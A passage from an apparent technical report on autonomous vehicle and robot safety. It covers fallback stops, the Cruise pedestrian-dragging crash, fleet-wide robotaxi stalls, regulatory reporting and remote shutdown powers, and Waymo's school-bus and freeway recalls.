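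Until ISO 25785-1 appears, each factory has to decide for itself how much space to keep clear around a humanoid, and research may not provide the missing guidance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, including how to handle falls and hardware failures, while few dealt with standards.

### How a driverless car reaches a safe stop

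When an automated driving system (ADS) can't continue, it performs a fallback that ends in a minimal risk condition, which the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition.

1. The car detects the problem, such as a failed sensor or a flooded road.
2. If someone on board is supposed to take over, the car warns them and keeps driving while they get ready.
3. If nobody takes over in time, or there is nobody to warn, the car chooses where to stop.
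4. The car stops, applies the parking brake, switches on its hazard lights if needed and alerts remote staff.

The second step is still under discussion. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed amendments to the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. If the user is not properly engaged when the time runs out, the car would have to end the handover and perform the fallback. During a handover, the car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the user drove dangerously. The user would have to be physically able to operate the controls, and touching the steering wheel would no longer be the test. This is an improvement because someone can keep a hand on the wheel while turning round to a child in the back seat.

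The proposed UN guidance gives four examples of the third step, according to GlobalAutoRegs: stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway, or in the nearest parking spot. A guide from BSI, the British standards body, considers the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final condition together and aims for the lowest overall risk. For example, suppose a car on a motorway loses one of its two brake circuits. The invented figures below are the number of crashes expected in 10,000 such events.

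| Option | During the manoeuvre | While waiting for help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Pull onto the shoulder | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Drive to the next exit | 12 | 0.1 | 12.1 |

The shoulder is the best choice here. If the fault were only a dirty camera, and the drive to the exit were a tenth as dangerous, the exit would be best, at 1.3. The car therefore has to determine how much of its driving ability it has lost.

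Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, used five levels for this, according to an engineering report it filed with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, with tighter limits if needed, and return for repair |
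| 3 | Performance at risk | Pull over and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

### What has to keep working during the stop

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) slows at 4 metres per second squared:

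time = v/a = 20/4 = 5 seconds

distance = v²/2a = 400/8 = 50 metres

Harder braking would be quicker but not necessarily safer. Suppose another car follows 30 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The second car stops in time if the first slows at 4 metres per second squared, but hits it at about 36 kilometres per hour if the first slows at 8.

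The car has to steer throughout those five seconds. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car whose wheels stayed straight would end up about 6 metres off its path, in another lane or off the road. The car therefore needs a second steering motor. It also needs a second way to brake, and if that backup slows the car at only 2 metres per second squared, the stop takes 10 seconds and 100 metres.

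Both backups need electricity. A second battery helps only if a short circuit in the first cannot drain it, so engineers put a switch between the two batteries that opens when it detects a fault. The backup computer needs enough sensors of its own to find the lane and any obstacles.

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) recommends a minimum equipment list, which names the subsystems that must be free of faults in each driving mode. The list needs to include backup systems. A car using its backup steering motor may drive normally, but it has no backup if that motor fails, so it should not pick up another passenger.

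### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise commissioned two reports, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged their timelines and drew safety lessons that neither report covered.

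The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
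| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
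| 5.8 s | The car detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest with her underneath |

Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. First, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, because just beforehand the relevant lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. This triggered a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. Second, the car's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop even though the car was already in the outermost lane.

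A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not track them. The car stopped dragging her only because her body's resistance interfered with a wheel, which the software treated as a problem with the car. Otherwise it might have driven up to 100 feet. Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

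Exponent's own figures suggest that the car could have avoided the woman if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, although Exponent wrote that it might not have been able to. The Cruise car was then about 23 metres from the point of impact, and braking at 4 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 8 metres. Koopman argues that the car could have avoided her even if it had reacted only when she entered its lane. That is true in theory, but only if it had commanded the brakes the moment she landed. A human driver, who typically needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, would probably have hit her too. But Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

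More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, staff played, or tried to play, a video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

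Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that the updated version would have kept the car still. By January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations.

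Pulling over is a good response to a scraped door but a terrible one when someone is under the car. The software was wrong about what had happened, and it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving the car again, which left no time for anyone to correct it. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff, who connected within five seconds, so waiting for them would have done little harm. After an impact, a car should stay where it is until someone has checked what happened, unless staying is clearly more dangerous, for instance on a level crossing. It should also keep track of who was nearby. If a pedestrian disappears from the sensors just before an impact, the car should assume that it has hit them.

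### What the UN rules leave open

Koopman notes that the standard definition of a minimal risk condition, from the engineering body SAE, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The stop does not have to be the least risky one available. "Mitigated" is therefore more accurate than "minimal", and a draft amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would replace one of the remaining references to a "minimal risk manoeuvre". The new term does not define which stops are safe enough.

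In October 2026, Britain gave the UN working group a list of open questions about how the rules should define the condition, how to assess its risk, when the driving system should switch itself off afterwards, and what the manufacturer must record and report. The answers may depend on why the car stopped, and the British paper lists collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the ODD, and users who fail to take over as possible reasons. A car that stopped for heavy rain could reasonably continue once the rain has passed, but a car that has hit something should wait for an inspection. A second British paper notes that the rules have no provisions for reactivating the system after a fault has cleared.

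The reporting rules also have a gap. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In April, SAE pointed out that manufacturers need not report a car that reaches one in an unsafe place, a term the rules don't define, or that causes conflicts on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under that requirement, a manufacturer would not have to report a car that parked itself on a level crossing. Regulators could miss a pattern of such stops until one led to a crash.

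In the United States, NHTSA has listed post-crash behaviour as a possible chapter of its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is collecting comments until 31 July 2027.

### When a robot loses its authorisation

A robot may also have to stop because it no longer has permission to act, for example when a supervisor cancels a job halfway through. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that factories should define approved exit states for this case. An emergency stop may be the wrong response because nothing is broken and nobody is in danger, and stopping halfway through a movement can create a hazard. But the robot can't finish the job either, because it is no longer authorised to, even if finishing would be safe.

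For an arm that feeds castings into a drilling machine, the exits might look like this.

| When permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| The gripper is empty and clear of the machine | Stop on the spot |
| The arm is holding a casting above the worker's opening | Put the casting down on the table, then stop |
| The casting is halfway into the drilling machine | Pull it out, put it down, then stop |

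Some factories already have part of such a plan. PackML, a common set of operating states for machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, may define suitable exits, but Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether they cover every case. He also recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. If the plan is wrong for only half a second of a 20-second cycle, each random test has a 2.5% chance of hitting that moment, so engineers need about 120 tests for a 95% chance of finding the error. They should therefore also withdraw permission at each grip, release and handover.

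Factories should also record who approved each exit and how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. A two-second delay may be acceptable for a cancelled job, but an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres in that time. The emergency stop therefore needs its own direct circuit and must override any exit the robot has already begun.

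## Watching and stopping a whole fleet

A company's robotaxis can block streets across a city even if each car is designed to stop safely. The cars all run the same software and rely on the same maps, servers and remote staff, so one defect or outage can affect hundreds of them within minutes.

### When every car has the same problem

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of stalling on any given day. If the stalls are independent, about ten cars stall per day, and more than 25 stall on the same day less than once a century. If the cause is a shared server, all 1,000 might stall together once every 100 days, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The average is still ten a day, so the company's yearly total would look the same, but crews equipped to recover ten cars a day could not quickly recover 1,000.

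Behaviour that is harmless in one car can also become a problem when every car does it. Suppose a car that reaches a dark traffic signal asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and the answer takes a minute. On an ordinary day, each of the 1,000 cars asks for help of some kind once every four hours, which keeps about four of the company's 12 on-duty workers busy.

Then the power fails across the city, and each car meets another dark signal after every five minutes of driving. The 12 workers can answer 12 requests a minute. Once they are all busy, the time between a request and the end of the answer is:

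wait = N/X − Z

Here N is the number of cars, X the number of answers per minute and Z the driving time between requests. The wait is 1,000/12 − 5, or about 78 minutes. At any moment, about 60 cars are moving and 940 are standing at junctions. The company would need about 170 remote workers to keep the cars moving. If the cars asked at only one dark signal in 50, the usual 12 workers would be enough.

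### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

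The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But Waymo's account omits how many cars got stuck and how long they waited, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Extra remote staff can't help a car that has lost its connection, so the car must be able to reach a parking place by itself. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker who sees only one car might tell it to proceed when the car in front can't move, so someone has to look at the whole queue and free the cars in the right order.

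Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also weakens a human check Waymo had introduced as a precaution. If staff would have corrected one in every 1,000 crossings, removing the check from 7,000 crossings would lead to about seven wrong decisions. Waymo therefore needs evidence that its cars decide correctly without help.

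Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. This is reasonable, since an earthquake could knock out traffic lights, cut the cars' connections and block roads all at once. A company could test part of this by disconnecting some empty cars at night and counting how many reach a parking place without help.

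### The stalled cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'* reports that Baidu has more than 500 robotaxis in the city, so roughly a fifth of the fleet stalled.

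The cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lane of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. There were no reports of injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stalled cars from behind.

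Several news organisations and the police confirm the mass stall, but "system failure" could mean a fault in a server, the network or the cars' own software. The remedy depends on the cause. A car that stops because it has lost contact with a server needs software that lets it park on its own. If the driving software crashes, the car needs a separate backup computer.

A stop that is tolerable for one car may be unacceptable when 100 cars do it at once. In the invented motorway example in the previous section, waiting in the lane led to a crash about once in 100 stops. If 100 cars stop like that on the same evening, the company should expect about one crash.

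### Warning signs before a crash

Companies monitor their fleets with safety performance indicators. Lagging indicators count harm, such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators count events that tend to precede harm, such as hard braking, following too closely or running a red light.

Leading indicators reveal a change sooner because the events they count are more common. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, or about 4,000 times a week. Chance typically shifts that total by about 60, so if a software update raises the rate by 10%, the extra 400 events will stand out within a week. A doubling of the injury crash rate could go unnoticed for that long, as the Waymo figures showed. Engineers still have to find out why the number of hard-braking events rose, since the cause may be heavy rain or an update that makes the cars brake earlier and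 more safely.

An indicator is useful only if it is related to crashes. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission presented a test of several indicators to the UN working group in October 2026. The data came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision.

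The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that an indicator scores a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect indicator would give 1. Headway therefore ranks such a pair correctly 88% of the time, but this doesn't mean it predicts 88% of crashes. If the scores for crashes and normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of normal driving would catch about 66% of crashes with headway and 53% with time to collision.

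Nearly all the flags would be false, as with the runtime monitors described earlier. If one stretch of driving in a million ends in a crash, only about one headway flag in 150,000 would be genuine. Headway would be useless as an alarm in a single car, but a company can still compare the number of flags from one week to the next.

The crashes in SHRP2 involved human drivers, and software may fail in other ways. Headway, for example, gives no warning when a car with no vehicle ahead is about to drive into a flooded street. A reviewer should also ask how long before each crash the researchers measured headway, because it is always short just before a car hits the one in front. A company can also improve an indicator without making its cars safer, for example by programming them to brake just below the threshold for hard braking. The company should therefore track several indicators and check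 each against its own crashes.

### What manufacturers must report under the UN rules

The UN rules combine periodic reports with reports on individual events, called occurrences. In a comment on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, lists some of the thresholds for "significant" and "critical" occurrences. These thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck.

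The Alliance objects that "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and that minor sensor damage can leave an automated car undrivable and in need of towing. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's standing order, which manufacturers already follow. The objection about towing is fair if the aim is to measure crash severity. But a fleet whose cars break down after light bumps strands people in traffic, so regulators have reason to count those cases, perhaps in the periodic reports.

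The rules also use delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. Delta-V is a poor measure of danger to pedestrians because a two-tonne car that hits a 75-kilogram person at 30 kilometres per hour slows by only about 1 kilometre per hour. The rules therefore need the injury threshold as well.

Mass stalls may be hard to spot in these reports. If a hundred cars come to a stable stop in a traffic lane, each may have reached a mitigated risk condition, and on SAE's reading, described earlier, the manufacturer would not have to report any of them as failing to do so.

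The European Commission proposed in October 2026 that occurrences have objective, measurable criteria and that manufacturers also report leading indicators, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Findings would also have to inform corrective action and reviews of the vehicle's approval. Britain pointed out the same month that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent, so manufacturers may not all report the same events.

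### From one closed street to the whole fleet

Remote staff can intervene in several ways, which Britain has proposed grouping into four categories. During a power cut, they might work like this:

- Remote fleet management: someone observing the fleet notices that 30 cars have stopped in one district.
- Remote assistance: a worker tells a car that the signal ahead is dark, and the car keeps driving itself.
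- Remote driving: a person steers a stuck car to the kerb from a distance.
- Remote termination: a command disables automated driving until someone withdraws it.

The UN text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Britain also suggests considering requirements for how a car must perform when expected remote support does not arrive. The San Francisco power cut is a strong argument for such requirements.

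A company can restrict its own fleet at any time, but other bodies need legal powers to do so. The table lists actions from narrowest to broadest, using California as an example. The times are rough estimates for cars with a working connection.

| Action | Who can order it | How fast it works | Passengers already on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a street | The company; local emergency officials for an emergency zone | Minutes | The car takes another route or drops them nearby |
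| Add a weather limit | The company; the state's motor vehicle department (DMV) | Minutes for the company, days or longer for the DMV | The car finishes the trip if the road is safe, or parks |
| Close a road type | The company; the DMV | The same | The car leaves the road at the next exit |
| Pause a city | The company; the DMV, by restricting or suspending a permit | Bookings stop at once, but the streets may take an hour to clear | Most finish their trips |
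| Remote termination | The company | Seconds to send, plus the time each car needs to stop | They wait for help or get out where the car stops |

Remote termination is the right choice if the software is doing something dangerous everywhere, such as ignoring red lights. If the problem is confined to one district, shutting down the whole fleet would strand passengers elsewhere who were in no danger. Even when a full shutdown is justified, the company should not let every car stop in its lane. It can have the cars park before disabling them, unless driving to a parking place is too risky.

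Narrow restrictions work only if the company knows where the danger is. In April 2026, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Closing that road to the fleet would not have helped when the next storm flooded a different one. A rainfall limit would cover more streets, but water can remain after the rain stops. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests that any narrower limits Waymo had set since April were not enough.

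Companies have a reason to try the narrow limit before pausing service. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so pausing a tenth of its service for one day would cancel about 7,000 rides. Some of those passengers would drive themselves, which also carries a risk. But while engineers are still identifying the dangerous streets, a pause is the only limit they can set without knowing which those are. They can narrow the pause once they know more.

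### What California can order

A regulator whose only option is to suspend a company's permit may hesitate to act on a limited fault. California's April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, locations and speed, or the weather it drives in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets.

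The rules also give the DMV earlier warnings. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. They must also report the miles they drive, so the department can calculate how often these events occur per mile.

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026) warns that the department may restrict, suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer does not pass a notice to it within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases. The notices record dangerous driving that crash reports miss, but only when an officer sees it. The number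 of notices may therefore rise because more police are on the street, even if the software has not become worse.

The emergency provisions took effect on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Local emergency officials can send companies an electronic map of an area that their vehicles must leave and stay out of. A company has two minutes to direct its fleet out and must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

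The two minutes do not include the drive out of the zone. A car 1 kilometre from the edge, in traffic moving at 5 kilometres per hour, needs 12 minutes to leave, and meanwhile it takes up road space that residents may need to escape. The rules require vehicles inside the zone to leave, although parking them, as Waymo did during the power cut, might sometimes be better. An order cannot reach a car whose mobile network has failed.

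### A recovery plan for the fleet

The European Commission's October 2026 proposals for the UN rules include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. The Commission also wants to separate the responsibilities of the manufacturer, which designs the car, from those of the operator, which runs the service. These proposals matter in a mass stall because the manufacturer may be the only one able to repair the software, while the operator has the staff and tow trucks.

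A useful plan for stopping a fleet would name the person authorized to pause service in a city without the sales department's approval. It would list parking places for each district and the streets to clear first, and explain how to reach passengers when the app does not work. It also needs realistic numbers. If 100 cars have to be moved by hand and ten crews take 20 minutes over each, the last passenger waits 200 minutes. With 20 crews, the wait is 100 minutes. A regulator could ask for a drill with 20 cars before allowing the fleet to grow.

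### Protecting the stop command

A command that can stop 1,000 cars is an attractive target. An attacker who can forge it could cause a mass stall, and one who can block it could keep defective cars on the road.

The company adds a digital signature to each command to prevent forgery. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but every car can check. Each command also needs a serial number and an expiry time, so that an attacker cannot record a genuine command and send it again later. The company can require two people with separate keys to sign a command that affects a whole city. This might add a minute's delay, so one signature should be enough to stop a single dangerous car. The command should start the car's normal fallback rather than cut its power, so that even a forged command lets the car stop under control.

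Blocking is harder to prevent because a car may be unable to distinguish a jammed signal from an ordinary gap in coverage. One solution is to give the car permission to drive that expires unless the company renews it. If permission lasts two minutes, a brief network failure stops the whole fleet. If it lasts an hour, a car could drive 25 miles at 25 mph after the company tried to stop it. A compromise is to let permission last ten minutes, after which the car drives to the nearest parking place instead of stopping in its lane.

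The older UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks but does not specify how stop commands should be designed. Britain has also pointed out that the new rules do not require cars to record a remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without that record, investigators may not be able to tell whether a car stalled because of a fault or a remote command.

### Factory robots that share one model

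Robots in different factories can also share a learned model that the manufacturer updates through the cloud. Suppose 2,000 robots are spread evenly across 40 warehouses, each robot moves 500 containers a day, and an update raises the share they drop from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. A single warehouse would go from about one drop a day to two or three, which could easily be chance. Across all 40, the total would rise from 50 to 100, far more than chance could explain. Only someone who sees the combined data would notice the problem on the first day.

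The manufacturer therefore needs drop, contact and protective-stop counts from every customer, along with the software version each robot was running. Customers may hesitate to share this data because it reveals how much work a site does. The contract should specify before delivery what data the customer will share and whether the manufacturer may stop robots in the customer's building. A manufacturer that knows about a defect still can't tell whether a robot is holding a casting above someone's hands, which only people at the site can know. It is therefore sensible for the manufacturer to withdraw permission and for each robot to follow the exit plan its site has approved.

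Parts of such a system already exist. VDA 5050, a German specification for communication with mobile robots, lets a central controller tell robots of different makes to pause. It does not provide a safety function, so a site still needs its emergency stops. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines where relevant. This function must let a supervisor receive information from the machine remotely and stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. If every robot depends on the same cloud service for this function, an outage will stop them all, so the site should run it on local equipment.

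## Changing the software and returning to service

A company that has restricted or stopped its machines has to repair the software and then decide when the machines can return to service. That decision is difficult because a repaired machine can run for months before it encounters a situation the repair doesn't cover. Waymo updated its whole fleet after incidents with school buses, and again after incidents in freeway construction zones, and in both cases its cars later repeated much the same behavior.

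### The repair procedure

Suppose a robotaxi stops for a school bus and then drives on while children are still getting out.

1. Contain the danger. The company restricts where or when the cars drive, before anyone knows the cause.
2. Reproduce the failure. Engineers run the recorded scene in simulation, with the same software version, until the simulated car makes the same mistake.
3. Find the cause. They change one detail at a time, such as the traffic behind the car, until the mistake disappears.
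4. Change a rule, the map or the training data.
5. Retest the failure in many variations, then everything else the software could already do.
6. Release the new version in stages.
7. Compare failures per encounter before and after, and lift the restriction only if the new rate is low enough.

Containment measures also need checking. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its cars' weather limits and updated their maps by 20 April 2026. The cars were still entering flooded streets in May.

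In step 4, a map change is the quickest and easiest to test, but it helps only at the locations it covers. A rule such as "never move while the bus's stop arm is out" works on every street, provided the car detects the arm. If it doesn't, engineers usually have to retrain the network, which can change how the car behaves in scenes unrelated to buses.

### How retraining damages behaviour that worked

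A network uses the same internal numbers, called weights, for every picture. Suppose a tiny network decides whether to wait behind a vehicle by scoring two clues:

score = w₁ × red lights + w₂ × size

The car waits if the score is at least 1. At first, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0.1, and the car drives past a bus whose lights are half hidden. Retraining raises w₂ to 0.7.

| Scene | Red lights | Size | Score before | Score after |
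|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus, lights in full view | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| School bus, lights half hidden | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Parked lorry with hazard lights on | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The car now waits for the half-hidden bus, but it also gets stuck behind the lorry. The reason is easy to see with two weights, but a real network has millions, so engineers have to find such side effects by testing. They can make side effects less likely by mixing the new training data with examples of behaviour that already worked.

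A regression suite is a collection of tests that every new version must pass, including one for each past failure. The total number of failures can fall even when a new version introduces some. If the old version fails 50 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 40, the new version may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 15. Engineers need to examine those 15 before release, because even one could be serious, for example if it involves a child.

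The suite covers only situations that someone put into it. In shadow running, the new version receives live sensor data and makes decisions while the old version drives, and engineers examine where the decisions differ. Suppose a fleet meets 400 stopped school buses a week and the new version would wrongly drive past one in 100. Shadow running on every car would reveal about four of these errors in the first week, without endangering anyone. Shadow running requires enough computing power to run both versions at once and, like a replayed drive, can't show how other road users would have reacted to the new version.

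Releasing in stages limits how many cars have a new fault, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. With the new version on 1% of this fleet, those cars would meet four school buses in a week and have a 4% chance of revealing the fault. With it on 10% of the fleet, the chance is 33%.

If a release turns out to be harmful, the company can roll back to the previous version. This also brings back the faults the new version fixed, and it works only if the old version can still use the current maps and servers. The company should therefore practise the rollback before the release.

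### The school-bus recall

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off nearby. Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After the release, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off.

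The old feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. A regression suite could have caught the combination only if it included a long enough wait beside a school bus.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that such events were increasing. A company committee approved a hotfix (an update outside the normal release schedule) on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, the company decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. In the United States, a recall is a formal declaration of a safety defect, and the cars can stay on the road if an update repairs it. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

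Waymo said in December that the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But Austin's school district had reported at least five violations after Waymo told it about a fix (BGR, *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that cannot explain two further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating.

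In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy works, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks had passed since. At a constant weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the remedy. If just over half did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters. Judging the remedy requires the actual incident counts and the number of buses the cars met.

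Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but a citation requires an officer or a camera to see the violation, and the first event in Waymo's filing did not lead to one. Few school buses run in summer, which also reduces the chances of a citation.

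The filing explains the original fault but not the later incidents. The hotfix may have missed some versions of the same conflict, or a later release may have brought the fault back. The cars may also have failed to recognise the stop arm, which would look the same to a bystander but need a different repair. These are guesses, and finding the causes is one aim of the federal query.

### How many clean encounters a fix needs

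Suppose Waymo wanted to show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000. It would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, by the 3/N rule. Allowing one failure would raise the number to about 4,740, and allowing two would raise it to about 6,300. As in robot trials, the company would have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow.

Software that only just meets the limit will usually fail this test. If the repaired version fails once in 2,000 encounters, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 30,000.

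At 400 encounters a week, 3,000 would take seven and a half school weeks. They also need to be varied. If only 300 involve a bus coming the other way, the test can show only that the failure rate for oncoming buses is below about 1%.

Simulation can supply many of the encounters if engineers test two possible failures separately. The car may not detect that the bus is loading, or it may detect this and move anyway. Engineers can test detection by running the new software on recordings of real buses that they didn't use to train it. They can test the decision to wait or move in a reactive simulation, varying how long the bus waits and what the traffic behind it does.

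Each part might get half of the permitted failure rate, or one failure in 2,000 runs. For 95% confidence overall, each part needs 97.5% confidence, which takes about 7,400 runs without a failure. As with repeated robot trials, 7,400 variations of 50 recorded buses would be much weaker evidence.

Simulated runs count as evidence only where matched real-world tests have shown the simulator to be accurate, and analysing the failure as two separate parts can miss faults that appear only when all the car's systems run together. The company therefore still needs to test the car in real encounters, at first with a safety driver. A few hundred encounters would not prove a failure rate of one in 1,000, but they could reveal that the simulator is badly wrong.

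### The freeway recalls

The freeway case began with cars driving past signs for closed ramps.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter planned construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
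| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the cars, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
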